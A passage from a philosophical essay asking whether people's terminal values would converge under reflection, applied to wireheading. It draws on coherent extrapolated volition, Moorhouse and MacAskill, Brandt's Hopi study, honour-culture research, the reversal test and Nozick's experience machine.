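Where people's wishes do not cohere, the machine should leave their options open. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page on the same idea, Yudkowsky gives the example of people who all want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The machine should protect them from the paperclip maximiser and let them choose their own pizza. If people's wishes seemed not to cohere about anything, even paperclips, he would suspect that someone had defined extrapolation badly. The 2004 essay does allow that there may be nothing humanity wants, in which case the machine should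 not force a result, and the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

People's views on wireheading might converge, as with the paperclips, or vary, as with the pizza. If nearly everyone, after reflection, strongly wanted nobody to do it, the machine would have a reason to prevent it. If people's considered wishes about their own brains differed, the machine would leave the choice to them. The proposal covers both cases but doesn't establish which one is true.

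Yudkowsky gave some reasons to expect agreement. People may disagree because they have guessed differently about a fact, have not thought long enough, or are acting on impulses they would rather not have. He also thought that benevolent wishes add up while hostile ones cancel out. Two groups that hate each other want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone. But this last argument is about how people want to treat others, and two people who love everyone equally may still disagree about what to do with their own brains.

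Yudkowsky also did not expect people to agree about everything. In 2004 he thought it quite unlikely that a single moral theory was waiting for everyone to discover it, and he later wrote that humans probably do not all start from the same implicit moral questions. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, cite his essay for the view that all disagreement comes down to misunderstanding, because everyone's better self would endorse the same objective. They think that ways of settling conflicts hold societies together despite differences that no argument could remove. This criticism applies better to the view they describe than to Yudkowsky's proposal, which has rules for lasting disagreement. Societies also need ways of settling conflicts whether or not their members' differences would survive reflection,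 so we cannot infer from their success which kind of difference they have.

Extrapolation also differs from predicting what people will come to want. On the later page, Yudkowsky imagines that in a thousand years everyone might have accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. He treats this as a reason not to defer to whatever a future civilisation thinks. Its members would all approve of wireheading, but they would agree because their brains had been damaged, much as the person in Sotala's example wants pain after being rewired to seek it.

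### Why present agreement may not last

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that convergence is unlikely, where convergence means that most people with power come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and then want to bring it about. The essay is about the whole world rather than one person's life, but much of its argument applies to both.

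Humans may not share their deepest values, even though people with very different outlooks agree today on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, and often disagree only about facts. For example, two people may dispute the legalisation of euthanasia because they expect it to affect society differently. Health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose, so people can value them for different reasons. An ethical hedonist and someone who thinks that what is good for people is getting what they want will both support a hospital, though neither values health for its own sake.

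Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this agreement to break down as people become better at getting exactly what they value. A life designed to contain as much pleasure as possible might become unvarying bliss with hardly any desires. A hedonist would think this life was steadily improving, while someone who values satisfied desires might think it was getting worse. The example is very close to wireheading, which may be why people who agree about hospitals disagree about it.

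Social pressure can also make people's values look more alike than they are. Someone who voices strange moral opinions risks disapproval and has a harder time trading or cooperating with others. Outward conformity can then turn into real belief. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the United States government pressured it intensely, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their present view may be correct, but it did not come from reflection alone.

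The Forethought essay also points out that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may be close now and still end up far apart. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 metres must still be close together, whatever directions they take. If they each walk 100 miles, a difference of only 5 degrees in direction will put them almost 9 miles apart. If they instead chose a new direction at random after every step, the gap would grow more slowly, but it would still typically be ten times as wide after 100 steps as after one.

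The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. If they were both descending into the same valley, walking further would bring them closer. Suppose two people's views begin 16 units apart and each round of reflection halves the distance between each view and some common point. The gap shrinks to 8, then 4, then 2. *science informed normativity* describes both possibilities when people reformulate their values in light of a new understanding of the world. Similar values could end up far apart because of small differences in how people reformulated them, or values that looked very different could turn out to concern the same thing. So people's lack of reflection is a reason not to rely on their present agreement, but we need a further argument to know whether more reflection would bring their views together.

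Agreement on most questions may not be enough either. Two people might both put curing easily curable diseases first and ending extreme poverty second, but later reach a point where the best next step by one person's values rules out the best next step by the other's. They may reach that point quickly when a choice mainly affects the person making it. A hedonist and someone who values contact with reality might give a friend the same advice about sleep, exercise and toothache for forty years, then disagree completely when the friend is offered a pleasure machine.

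### If there are independent moral facts

Moorhouse and MacAskill then consider two cases, one where *moral realism* is true and one where it is false. Moral realism is the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is true, careful thinkers have a moral truth to discover, so their beliefs are more likely to converge. But that truth might be strange and far from what people want, and people who discovered it might not act on it.

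Philosophers disagree about how closely moral belief and motivation are connected. *Internalists* hold that anyone who really believes stealing is wrong will be at least somewhat reluctant to steal. If they are right, people might avoid learning moral truths that would make them act against their interests, as some of us avoid lectures about giving to charity. *Externalists* hold that a person can have the belief without the motivation. In that case, everybody might learn the truth and many might ignore it, as some people accept that they ought to give to charity but don't.

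People's values might also differ from the truth about what is good for them. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the possibility that hedonism is the correct account of what is good for a person. They allow that people might still prefer not to turn themselves into machines for producing good experiences, and that this might be reasonable. In that case, one account of a good life would be true for everyone, even though their terminal values had not converged on it.

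They do not think that advice from highly intelligent AI systems would close the gap. Such advisers could settle factual disputes and point out mistakes in reasoning, and they might show each person what he would value after millions of years of thought. But he might not want to adopt those values. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of reflection you would no longer see any justification for putting your partner's interests ahead of a stranger's. You might buy the present anyway. In Gibbard's terms, your loyalty may be an ideal that you want to act on even if you would one day stop caring about it. If so, buying the present isn't obviously a mistake.

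### If there are none

If there are no independent moral facts, something else would have to lead people to the same values. The simplest *subjectivist* view, on which an outcome is better for you to promote if you prefer it, makes agreement very unlikely, because people prefer different things. A more sophisticated subjectivist appeals to what you would prefer after an idealised process of reflection. But if one process were objectively correct for everybody, it would be the kind of objective standard that subjectivists doubt. The alternative is for each person to use the process he prefers, in which case people can start with different preferences and reflect on them by different methods.

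The Forethought essay calls the choices that remain open *free parameters*, meaning that nothing forces people to make them the same way. Some concern values. Two people who both want as much pleasure in the world as possible still have to decide what counts as pleasure, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. People who value several things must also decide how to trade them off, and whether each additional amount of something is worth less than the last.

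Other free parameters belong to the method of reflection. People have to decide how to resolve conflicts among their preferences, how much to trust their intuitions against a simple theory, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far from their original values they are prepared to go. An invented example shows how one of these could determine a verdict. Ruth and Omar both have the intuition that life in a pleasure machine would be worth 20 points out of 100. They also both feel the attraction of a simple theory on which it would be worth 100. They give their ordinary lives 60 points. Each combines theory and intuition by the formula

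considered value = *t* × 100 + (1 − *t*) × 20,

where *t* is how far they trust the theory, from 0 to 1. The machine wins if this comes to more than 60, which happens when *t* is above 0.5.

| | Trust in the theory (*t*) | Considered value of the machine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.25 | 40 | refuse |
| Omar | 0.75 | 80 | accept |

They have the same intuitions, understand the same theory and do the sum correctly. They could reflect on how much to trust simple theories, but they would need a method for that too. In science, people come to trust simple theories when those theories predict what happens. If there are no independent moral facts, it is hard to see what could serve as a similar test for moral theories. Yudkowsky makes the similar point that nobody can define wisdom by asking what they would think it was if they were wiser. The extrapolation has to begin with the standards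 a person has now, although those standards may improve along the way.

This argument is better at ruling out exact agreement than at showing that people would reach different verdicts. Moorhouse and MacAskill need near-exact agreement because they think a future has to meet very particular conditions to be close to the best possible, and that most alternatives would lose most of the value. The dispute about wireheading requires much less agreement. If Ruth's trust in the theory were 0.55, she and Omar would still disagree about how good the machine was, but both would accept it. The defender of wireheading can therefore admit that the dials can be set freely, but would need something about human beings to keep everyone's settings within the range where they accept the machine.

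### An anti-realist case for convergence

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that we might expect values to converge even if moral realism is false. Its central claim is that the extrapolated wishes of a substantial fraction of all possible minds, including ours, would roughly coincide. The author gives this a probability of about 75 per cent, but says the figure is not robust.

The evidence that people would agree is mainly that they can predictably make progress by thinking about morality, finding answers and arguments that would have persuaded their earlier selves. The author is also more likely to move towards the view of a clever person who has thought about a question for a long time than that person is to move towards the author's. If someone were about to gain control of the universe, the author would care less about that person's present moral views than about whether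 they would work hard to find out what was right. These intuitions are stronger for morality than for aesthetics, but weaker than for mathematics. They are also stronger for people from similar cultures, and the author's evidence about distant cultures comes mostly from reading past philosophers.

Some moral rules may be useful to almost any society. One that valued only paperclips and another that valued only staples would probably both forbid stealing, because theft would slow down production. They would still disagree about what to produce. So morality might be a mixture of rules that any society could work out and terminal values that it could not derive from anything else. The author suspects that human morality grew up largely in the service of making more humans, but that we are outgrowing this aim as we reflect. If that is right, three outcomes are possible:

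| Probability | What would happen after full reflection |
|---|---|
| 40% | Each human would have significantly different values. The agreement that reflection seems to produce now would be temporary and would eventually fall away. |
| 15% | Many humans would converge, but on something that depended on the peculiarities of our species, so there would be no reason to expect other minds to join them. |
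| 45% | Our values would converge on something more universal, which some alien minds would reach too, perhaps only those that also evolved in societies. |

The author's rough guesses add up to a 60 per cent chance that many humans would converge. But "many humans" may include only those who try to be moral and reflective, while the defender of wireheading needs everyone to converge. A contented hedonist with no interest in moral theory could remain outside the agreement. The author also leaves a 40 per cent chance that people's values would differ, which is large for an advocate of convergence.

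The author gives the middle outcome a low probability because it is more complicated than the others. It requires reflection to make human values converge with each other but not with those of other species. This judgment seems too harsh, because Tooby and Cosmides's argument about shared adaptations applies only within a species, which gives a reason why the species boundary might matter. The middle outcome is also the closest of the three to the 2011 argument.

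One commenter replied that the intuitions show that humans share some moral assumptions and some ways of making progress, but not that they share enough to converge. Conformity could also explain the overlap, in which case we should not expect to agree with societies we have never had contact with. Another commenter pointed out that evolution has repeatedly produced the same solution to a problem, such as the camera-like eyes of humans and octopuses. Those eyes converged because both species face the same laws of optics. Living together may likewise impose the same constraints on every society, which would explain why so many forbid theft. It is less clear that there is a best answer to how much reality a person should give up for pleasure.

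The essay also suggests that different minds might reach a common aim through some kind of bargain. A commenter objected that this would be a compromise between people who had not converged, which seems right. The Forethought essay, which treats compromise as more promising than convergence, gives the example of hedonists and people who value wisdom agreeing to build a society whose members have plenty of both pleasure and wisdom. Each side would still have its own terminal values and might choose differently if the agreement ended.

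Whether people would agree after long reflection doesn't depend much on whether moral realism is true. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* observes that a realist and an anti-realist could both predict that all humans will converge, and disagree only about whether the result is the real truth. A different realist and anti-realist could agree that humans will never converge. Since the question is what people would want after reflection, evidence about how they reflect should count for more than metaethics.

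### What reflection has done so far

The broadest evidence comes from history. According to the World Values Survey, which the Forethought essay cites, people in industrialising societies tend to move from traditional values towards secular ones, and from a concern with survival towards self-expression. Most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre two centuries ago. If reflection drove these changes, they are some evidence that it makes people's values converge.

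Moorhouse and MacAskill offer three other explanations. A single wave of liberal ideas may have spread because of accidents such as where the industrial revolution began and who won the Second World War. Industrial economies may reward liberal attitudes, in which case the trend could stop or reverse when the economy changes. Or countries may have grown more alike because similarity makes war less likely and trade easier. Sobel raised the same problem for Smith's historical evidence. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* concludes that a realist who appeals to past agreement needs historical evidence that rational argument produced it.

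The trend is also a poor guide to self-directed acts. As people in different countries become more concerned with self-expression, they increasingly agree that individuals should decide how to live. This agreement about who should choose may leave people freer to choose differently.

Experiments in which people discuss a moral question could separate the effect of argument from the effects of war and trade, but only if researchers design them to do so. Suppose eight people rate their willingness to use a pleasure machine from 0 to 10. They then split into two groups of four, discuss the question separately for a weekend, and rate their willingness again.

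| | Ratings before | Ratings after |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 3, 3, 4 |
| Second group | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 6, 7, 7, 8 |

Within each group, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings has fallen from 6 points to 2, so a researcher who looked at only one group would conclude that discussion had greatly reduced disagreement. But the eight people's ratings still range from 2 to 8, and the two groups, which began with the same average, are now 4 points apart. Perhaps each group had one persuasive member. If separate groups from different cultures repeatedly moved towards the same rating, that would be much better evidence that people would agree after long reflection.

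The researcher would also have to ask why people changed their minds. A person might accept the machine because he has learned that it is safe, which is a change in factual belief, or because he no longer cares whether his friends are real, which is closer to a change in terminal values. A weekend is also much shorter than the reflection these arguments are about, so even a large effect in either direction might not last.

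Philosophers have reflected longer than most people, and they still disagree. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, none of the three main kinds of ethical theory had majority support: *consequentialism*, which judges acts by their results; *deontology*, which holds that some acts are right or wrong in themselves; and *virtue ethics*, which starts from good character. This is evidence that a career of careful thought is not enough to make people agree about moral theory.

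But this disagreement among philosophers is only weak evidence against convergence in terminal values. Philosophers win attention by defending original positions, so they may maintain disagreements they would otherwise settle. They may also disagree in theory while agreeing about most cases. A consequentialist and a deontologist will both return a lost wallet, and neither theory by itself determines how much a person should value pleasure in his own life. The survey's question about the experience machine addresses that more directly.

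Agreement among philosophers would also be weak evidence that people in general would agree after long reflection. People who dislike abstract argument rarely become philosophers, so philosophers differ from other people even before their training. They then read many of the same books, learn from one another which intuitions to take seriously, and depend on other philosophers for jobs. If they all came to think that only pleasure matters, they might have discovered something about human values, or they might agree because of how they were selected, trained and hired. To tell which, we would need to know what equally thoughtful people with different temperaments and teachers came to believe.

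## How to tell whether a disagreement is about terminal values

Nobody can wait to see what people would want after endless reflection, but anyone can question two people who disagree now. A difference in terminal values is only one possible explanation of their disagreement, so it makes sense to look for the other explanations first. Philosophers and psychologists have worked out most of the necessary checks separately, and an interviewer could apply them in this order:

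1. Make sure both people are answering the same question.
2. Give them the same circumstances.
3. Give them the same facts, and check that they accept them.
4. Reverse the starting point, to see whether either of them is simply attached to things as they are.
5. Ask again at other times and in other moods.
6. Look for pressure to conform.
7. Ask what each would want for himself if his preferences were different.

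Suppose Nora climbs mountains alone and without a rope, and her friend Paul thinks she should stop. Nobody depends on Nora, so the dispute is mainly about her own life.

### The same question, circumstances and facts

If Paul says "I would never climb without a rope" and Nora says "I would", they are each describing themselves and can both be right, even if their terminal values differ. Their views conflict if Paul thinks nobody should climb without a rope and Nora thinks anyone with her skill should, or if they disagree about whether Nora should.

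They might also be arguing about a word. In *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, Dogramaci (2021) distinguishes disagreement in content, where two people's beliefs cannot both be true, from disagreement over what to do or how to use words. Nora and Paul might agree about the dangers of climbing and about whether she should go, but disagree only about whether to call her reckless.

This check can mislead in two ways. Paul may say "it's not for me" out of politeness when he thinks it is wrong for everyone. And people who use a word differently may still have a real dispute. Plunkett (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics*, examines the common argument that if two people genuinely disagree, they must mean the same thing by their words. Suppose Nora calls a climb "safe" if the chance of death is one in a thousand, while Paul requires one in a million. They mean different things by "safe" but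 may still disagree about whether she should go.

People with the same values can act differently because their circumstances differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology* mentions the suggestion that rich and poor societies treat the sick and elderly differently because they apply similar values under different economic conditions. Nora has twenty years of climbing experience and Paul has none, so the interviewer should ask them both about a climber with Nora's skill. It also helps to specify how much the climber enjoys climbing, since two people who care only about enjoyment may enjoy different things. But the specified circumstances must not include everything the climber values for its own sake, because that would leave no difference in values to find.

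The interviewer can then stipulate the facts, for example that the climb carries a one in a thousand chance of death. But people do not always believe what an interviewer tells them to assume. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick 2014) describes a study that tested for this. Researchers told Chinese students, and American students of European descent, about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. A riot would kill many people unless the authorities punished someone at once. The authorities did not know who the murderer was, so they framed an innocent man.

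The American students tended to say that this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say that it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment. The two groups did not differ significantly when asked whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused pain, which makes some factual misunderstandings unlikely. But they might still have disagreed about other facts, such as whether the authorities could keep the frame-up secret. Similarly, Paul might repeat the figure of one in a thousand while still picturing Nora's fall as almost certain.

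### Reversing the starting point

People often prefer an option because they already have it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a large chocolate bar and then offered to exchange it for the other. Random assignment should have given about half the students the gift they liked less, but around 90 per cent kept what they had. In a survey of Californian electricity customers, 60.2 per cent of those with a reliable supply preferred their existing service, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58.3 per cent preferred their own service and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

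Bostrom and Ord call an irrational preference for the existing state of affairs *status quo bias*. Their *reversal test* applies when someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse overall. The next step is to ask whether a change in the opposite direction would also make things worse. If they think it would, they have to explain why no change to the quantity could be an improvement. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. Most quantities have many possible values but few *local optima* (values better than those just above and below them), so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

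Their main example is intelligence. Many people think that safely raising everyone's intelligence would have bad consequences, but most of them would also object to lowering it. Similarly, suppose Paul has a one in 1,000 chance of dying in an accident this year. He would not double that risk for a beautiful climb, but he would not sell his motorbike to halve it either. He needs a reason to think his present level of risk is about right. He may have one, for example that riding is worth the danger to him and climbing is not.

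Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways to meet the challenge:

- Evolution may already have found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body.
- Changing may cost more than it is worth, which may be a reason for the United States not to adopt the metric system.
- The possible losses may outweigh the possible gains.
- A very large change might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person who existed before.

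Bostrom and Ord think none of these succeeds against raising intelligence. They add a *double reversal test* to deal with the costs of change. In it, a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and scientists use a permanent gene therapy to restore people's intelligence to its old level. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. Adding more poison to prevent this would be absurd. They infer that the same increase would have been good if there had never been any poison.

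The test is less useful for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. Clarke (2016) argues that the test applies in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that they overlooked one way of meeting its burden of proof.

Choices about one's own life raise a more serious difficulty. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have become fond of their mugs, which would not be irrational. They set this aside because they are interested in ethical judgements about consequences, which the judge's own likings should not decide. But a person's likings matter a great deal to what he should do with his own life. A man who would not exchange his old friends for more entertaining ones may value those particular people for their own sake. Reversing the starting point can reveal his attachment, but we need to know his reasons to tell whether it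 is a bias or a terminal value.

### Time, mood and other people

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that people should test their moral judgements against their *qualified attitudes*. John Doris and Stephen Stich explain in *As a Matter of Fact* that these are the attitudes people would have if they were impartial, fully and vividly aware of the relevant facts, and free from "abnormal" states of mind such as insanity, fatigue or depression. An interviewer cannot create these conditions, but can ask the same person on several different days. Paul may be especially opposed to climbing in the week after a friend's funeral, and Nora especially keen on it the morning after a good climb.

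A preference that disappears within days was probably not a settled terminal value. But a lasting preference may rest on a lasting mistake, or on depression, which can continue for years. A change of mind also doesn't show that the earlier preference was only instrumental, because terminal values may change, as they seem to when people become parents. It is also hard to decide which moods to discount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) notes that many philosophers treat the influence of emotion as a distortion, although emotions sometimes help people think well. Paul's fear, for example, may make him exaggerate the danger or make him properly aware of it.

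Pressure to conform can create a disagreement between members of different groups, or hide one within a group. Nora's friends at the climbing club might admire her courage and tease anyone who uses a rope. The interviewer could question her privately, or compare her answers with those of people who have left the club. Asking her whether she is conforming is not enough, because people often don't know where their judgements come from. Fitzpatrick cites research in which people immediately condemned certain acts, such as consensual incest between siblings, but could not name a principle that explained why.

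Evidence of social influence does not by itself show whether a value is terminal. Nora might have started climbing to please her father and now love it for its own sake. The test is whether she would still want to climb if nobody would approve or disapprove.

The last check uses Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. The interviewer asks Paul what he would want for himself if he came to love climbing as much as Nora does. If he would then want to climb, his present dislike is a taste, and he and Nora may agree that each should do what they enjoy. If he would still want to stay on the ground, he may have an ideal that Nora does not share.

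Paul may also have an instrumental reason for wanting a future self who loves climbing to stay at home, since an early death would deprive that self of many other pleasures. The interviewer can test this by asking him to suppose that climbing without a rope is as safe as walking. People are also likely to answer from their present point of view, because it is hard to imagine loving something they now dread. Finally, Paul's ideal may be existential in Gibbard's sense, in which case he does not expect Nora to share it.

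### Hopi attitudes to animals

Brandt looked for real disagreements that mistaken beliefs could not explain. Anthropologists had described very different moral outlooks, but their reports often left it unclear how much of the difference came from religious or other beliefs about the world. So he carried out his own study of the Hopi people in the American Southwest, published in 1954.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* recounts Brandt's best-known example. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. One man told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt expected many white Americans to object, and looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference. The Hopi he spoke to did not believe that animals felt no pain, or that animals would be rewarded after death for their suffering. According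 to *As a Matter of Fact*, they apparently thought of animals as closer to humans than the average white American did. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude", though he warned that the uncertainties of such fieldwork make it hard to be sure.

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objected that practices and statements get their meaning from the culture they belong to, so we cannot be sure that people from different cultures are judging the same thing when they seem to disagree. If she is right, the interviewer could never complete the first check. Doris, Stich and their co-authors reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that careful observation and interviews can justify conclusions about how values differ. Otherwise, nobody could use such evidence to show that cultures agree either.

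The second part of the reply does not help Brandt, because a lack of evidence on both sides would leave his conclusion unsupported. But it seems possible for a patient interviewer to find out what the Hopi thought about a bird on a string. A simpler and stronger objection to Brandt's results is that some belief he didn't ask about may explain the difference. Moody-Adams's objection is also weaker when two friends with the same language and upbringing disagree about how one of them should live.

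### Insults in the American North and South

Doris, Stich and the philosopher Alexandra Plakias later drew on research in the United States. In 1996 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that a *culture of honour* persists among white people in the American South, in which a man who does not answer an insult loses his reputation for strength. Many early settlers there came from remote parts of Britain where people lived by herding. Thieves could easily drive off a herd and the state did little to stop them, so a reputation for violence was useful. In Nisbett and Cohen's surveys, white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts.

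The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of their experiments. In one, they wrote to hundreds of employers around the country in the name of a hardworking 27-year-old from Michigan looking for a job. In some letters he admitted that he had been convicted of manslaughter. A man in a bar had boasted of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to a fight, and the man died in the fight. In the other letters he admitted stealing a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic than northern ones to the man convicted of manslaughter, but there was no regional difference for the car thief.

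The other experiment took place at the University of Michigan, with white male students from the North and the South. The researchers collected saliva, supposedly to measure blood sugar. As each student walked down a narrow corridor, a man working for the researchers bumped into him and swore at him. They then took more saliva and measured cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, and testosterone, which is associated with aggression. The approximate average increases were:

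| | Cortisol, no insult | Cortisol, insult | Testosterone, no insult | Testosterone, insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southerners | 40% | 85% | 4% | 14% |
| Northerners | 40% | 35% | 4% | 5% |

Doris and his co-authors think the disagreement about violence might well persist under ideal conditions. They know of no evidence that southerners reason worse than northerners, and the two groups seem to agree about the facts, including what counts as an insult. Southerners also don't seem to make exceptions just for themselves, since the employers sympathised with a stranger from Michigan.

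The experiments pass some of the seven checks better than others. All the employers who got the manslaughter letter judged the same man in the same circumstances. The students were living in the North, away from the neighbours who might have despised them for ignoring an insult, and a rise in testosterone is hard to fake. But hormones measured within minutes of an insult show how a man reacts, and he may wish he reacted differently. The surveys come closer to measuring what people endorse, though some men may have given the answer they thought a real man should give.

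The results also don't show whether southerners value honour for its own sake. Herding has nearly disappeared in the South, so the attitude has outlasted its original use, as we would expect if it had become a terminal value. But a reputation for toughness may still be useful wherever people take advantage of a man who backs down.

Other critics doubted that the two groups disagreed about right and wrong. Fraser and Hauser argued that northerners and southerners might both disapprove of violence after an insult and differ only in how strongly. Brian Leiter suggested southerners might just be more willing to forgive it. Fitzpatrick makes a similar point about the framed man. The Chinese and American students apparently both valued individual liberty and social harmony but weighed them differently. He thinks such differences may be less of a problem for moral realists than disagreement about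 basic values.

Differences in how people weigh the same values matter more when the question is whether everyone should make the same choice. Different weights can lead to opposite verdicts, as with the pleasure machine, so a difference in weights can be a difference in terminal values even if philosophers would not call it a fundamental moral disagreement.

Fitzpatrick's main objection is harder to answer. He draws on research suggesting that most moral judgements are quick intuitions that involve little conscious reasoning. If so, the people in these studies may never have tried to reach reflective equilibrium, and we don't know what they would think if they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that philosophers disagree about which influences on moral judgement count as shortcomings. Until they settle this, it may be premature to estimate how much moral disagreement would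 remain under ideal conditions.

More recent studies provide further candidates. Linda Abarbanell and Hauser found that rural Mayan people in Chiapas, Mexico, did not judge causing harm by acting to be worse than causing the same harm by failing to act. Urban Mayans living nearby and Western internet users judged the act to be substantially worse. Barrett and colleagues compared eight traditional small-scale societies with two Western ones, and found that a person's intentions made a large difference to moral judgements in some societies and little or none in others. These studies, like Brandt's and Nisbett and Cohen's, are mainly about how people treat others. They make it more plausible that people's basic evaluations differ, but we can't learn from them how people differ about their own lives.

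### Persistence and the comparison with evolution

The defender of wireheading compared disagreement about values with disagreement about evolution, where there is a correct answer however long people argue. Jonas (2019), in *Mathematical and moral disagreement*, points out that even mathematicians still dispute which axioms of set theory are true. Jonas adds that, on some accounts of mathematics, there can be mathematical facts despite this dispute, because more than one system of axioms can be correct. So we can't tell whether one side is wrong just from how long a disagreement has lasted.

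Some invented numbers make it possible to say how much persistence is worth. Suppose we start with a 50 per cent probability that two people's terminal values differ on some question. If their values differ, the chance that they will still disagree after years of argument is 0.95. If they share the same values, it is 0.80, because people miss facts, defend positions they have taken in public and copy their friends. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

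P(values differ | disagreement persists) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

Years of disagreement have raised the probability that the dispute is about terminal values only from 50 to 54 per cent. The defender is therefore nearly right about persistence. Persistent disagreement is weak evidence because it is almost as likely when people share their terminal values as when they don't.

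Now suppose an interviewer finds the errors each side is known to have made and corrects them. If the two people's values differ, the chance that their disagreement survives is 0.9. If they share their values, it is only 0.3, which allows for errors the interviewer missed. Starting from 54 per cent, survival raises the probability to

(0.54 × 0.9) / (0.54 × 0.9 + 0.46 × 0.3) ≈ 0.78.

Survival is three times as likely if the values differ (0.9 against 0.3), while persistence is only about 1.2 times as likely (0.95 against 0.80). Survival is therefore much stronger evidence that the values differ.

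Someone who treats different values as a last resort, as the defender did, might start at 10 per cent instead:

| Starting probability that values differ | After the disagreement persists | If it also survives correction | If correction removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 78% | 15% |
| 10% | 12% | 28% | 2% |

Many people who reject evolution don't know the evidence or misunderstand the theory, so we can name mistakes that, if corrected, might lead the two sides to agree. Anyone who claims that people's refusal to wirehead also rests on mistakes has to name those mistakes and show that people change their minds when corrected.

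A disagreement that survives correction is stronger evidence of a difference in terminal values if the correction was thorough. If the interviewer checked only a few facts, people with the same values would often go on disagreeing. If the chance of that rose from 0.3 to 0.7, the final figure in the first row would fall from 78 to 60 per cent. This is why Fitzpatrick's objection to the studies of honour matters in practice. Those studies checked for some errors but did not ask people to reflect at length.

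The seven checks overlap, so it would also be a mistake to triple the odds for each one, which would turn an even chance into a probability above 99.9 per cent. If Paul is frightened, for example, he may overestimate the danger, cling to his present way of life and be unable to imagine enjoying a climb. Three of the checks could then give the wrong answer for the same reason.

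## Applying the test to wireheading

People who disagree about wireheading may be thinking of different devices. Three come up repeatedly:

- *Bare stimulation*: a device acts directly on the brain's reward circuits, and the user feels bliss and experiences nothing else.
- *A simulated life*: a machine gives the user convincing experiences of friends, work and adventures, as Nozick's experience machine does.
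- *A raised mood*: a drug or an operation makes someone much happier while she goes on living in the ordinary world.

People judge bare stimulation, simulated lives and raised moods very differently. Kelly Inglis (2021) described a "universal pure pleasure machine" that would give everyone bare stimulation, and only 5.3 per cent of respondents thought this would be a good future. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29 per cent of people would accept a simulated life, 53 per cent would take an "experience pill", and 89 per cent would take a pill that improved their overall functioning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that someone who takes the experience pill still perceives the real world. She remains in her real situation, though her feelings no longer fit it. The pill therefore belongs with raised moods, and its popularity is weak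 evidence of how people judge simulated lives.

The questioner in the 2011 thread meant bare stimulation, while most of the experiments are about simulated lives. Their results carry over to bare stimulation only when people refuse the simulation. Someone who refuses because she wants contact with reality has the same reason to refuse bare stimulation, whereas someone who accepts may want the friendships and adventures in the simulated life and would refuse bliss without them. One participant in the thread would have entered a simulation with hardly any misgivings, as long as it left the user's memory intact and allowed contact with real people.

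### What Nozick's machine was meant to show

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can make you think you are writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two years. In the tank, you believe everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

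Nozick thought we would not plug into the experience machine, and gave three reasons. First, someone who wants to write a novel wants to actually write it, not just to have the experience of writing it. Second, we care what kind of people we are, but someone who has been in the tank for years is neither brave nor kind, only "an indeterminate blob". Third, the machine limits us to a reality that people have made, with no access to anything deeper.

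Nozick then imagined other machines that would meet some of these objections. A transformation machine could make you brave and kind before you entered the tank. A result machine could produce whatever effects you would have had on the world. He thought these would still not satisfy us, perhaps because we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality, and no machine can do that for us.

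In 1989 Nozick published a revised version of his experience machine thought experiment, in which the user enters for the rest of his life and friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines. He explained that the question is whether a life inside the machine would be the best life there is, not just better than a life of torture. If only our experiences matter to us, it should be the best. He also asked readers who would plug in to notice whether their first impulse had been to refuse. They might have overruled that impulse only because they already held the theory he was trying to test.

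The thought experiment could support two conclusions. The first is that people care about something besides their own experiences. The second is that something besides experience is good for a person, whatever that person wants. Nozick accepted both, and held that contact with reality matters "whether or not we desire it". If he was right, there is a single verdict on the machine, the opposite of the 2011 defender's.

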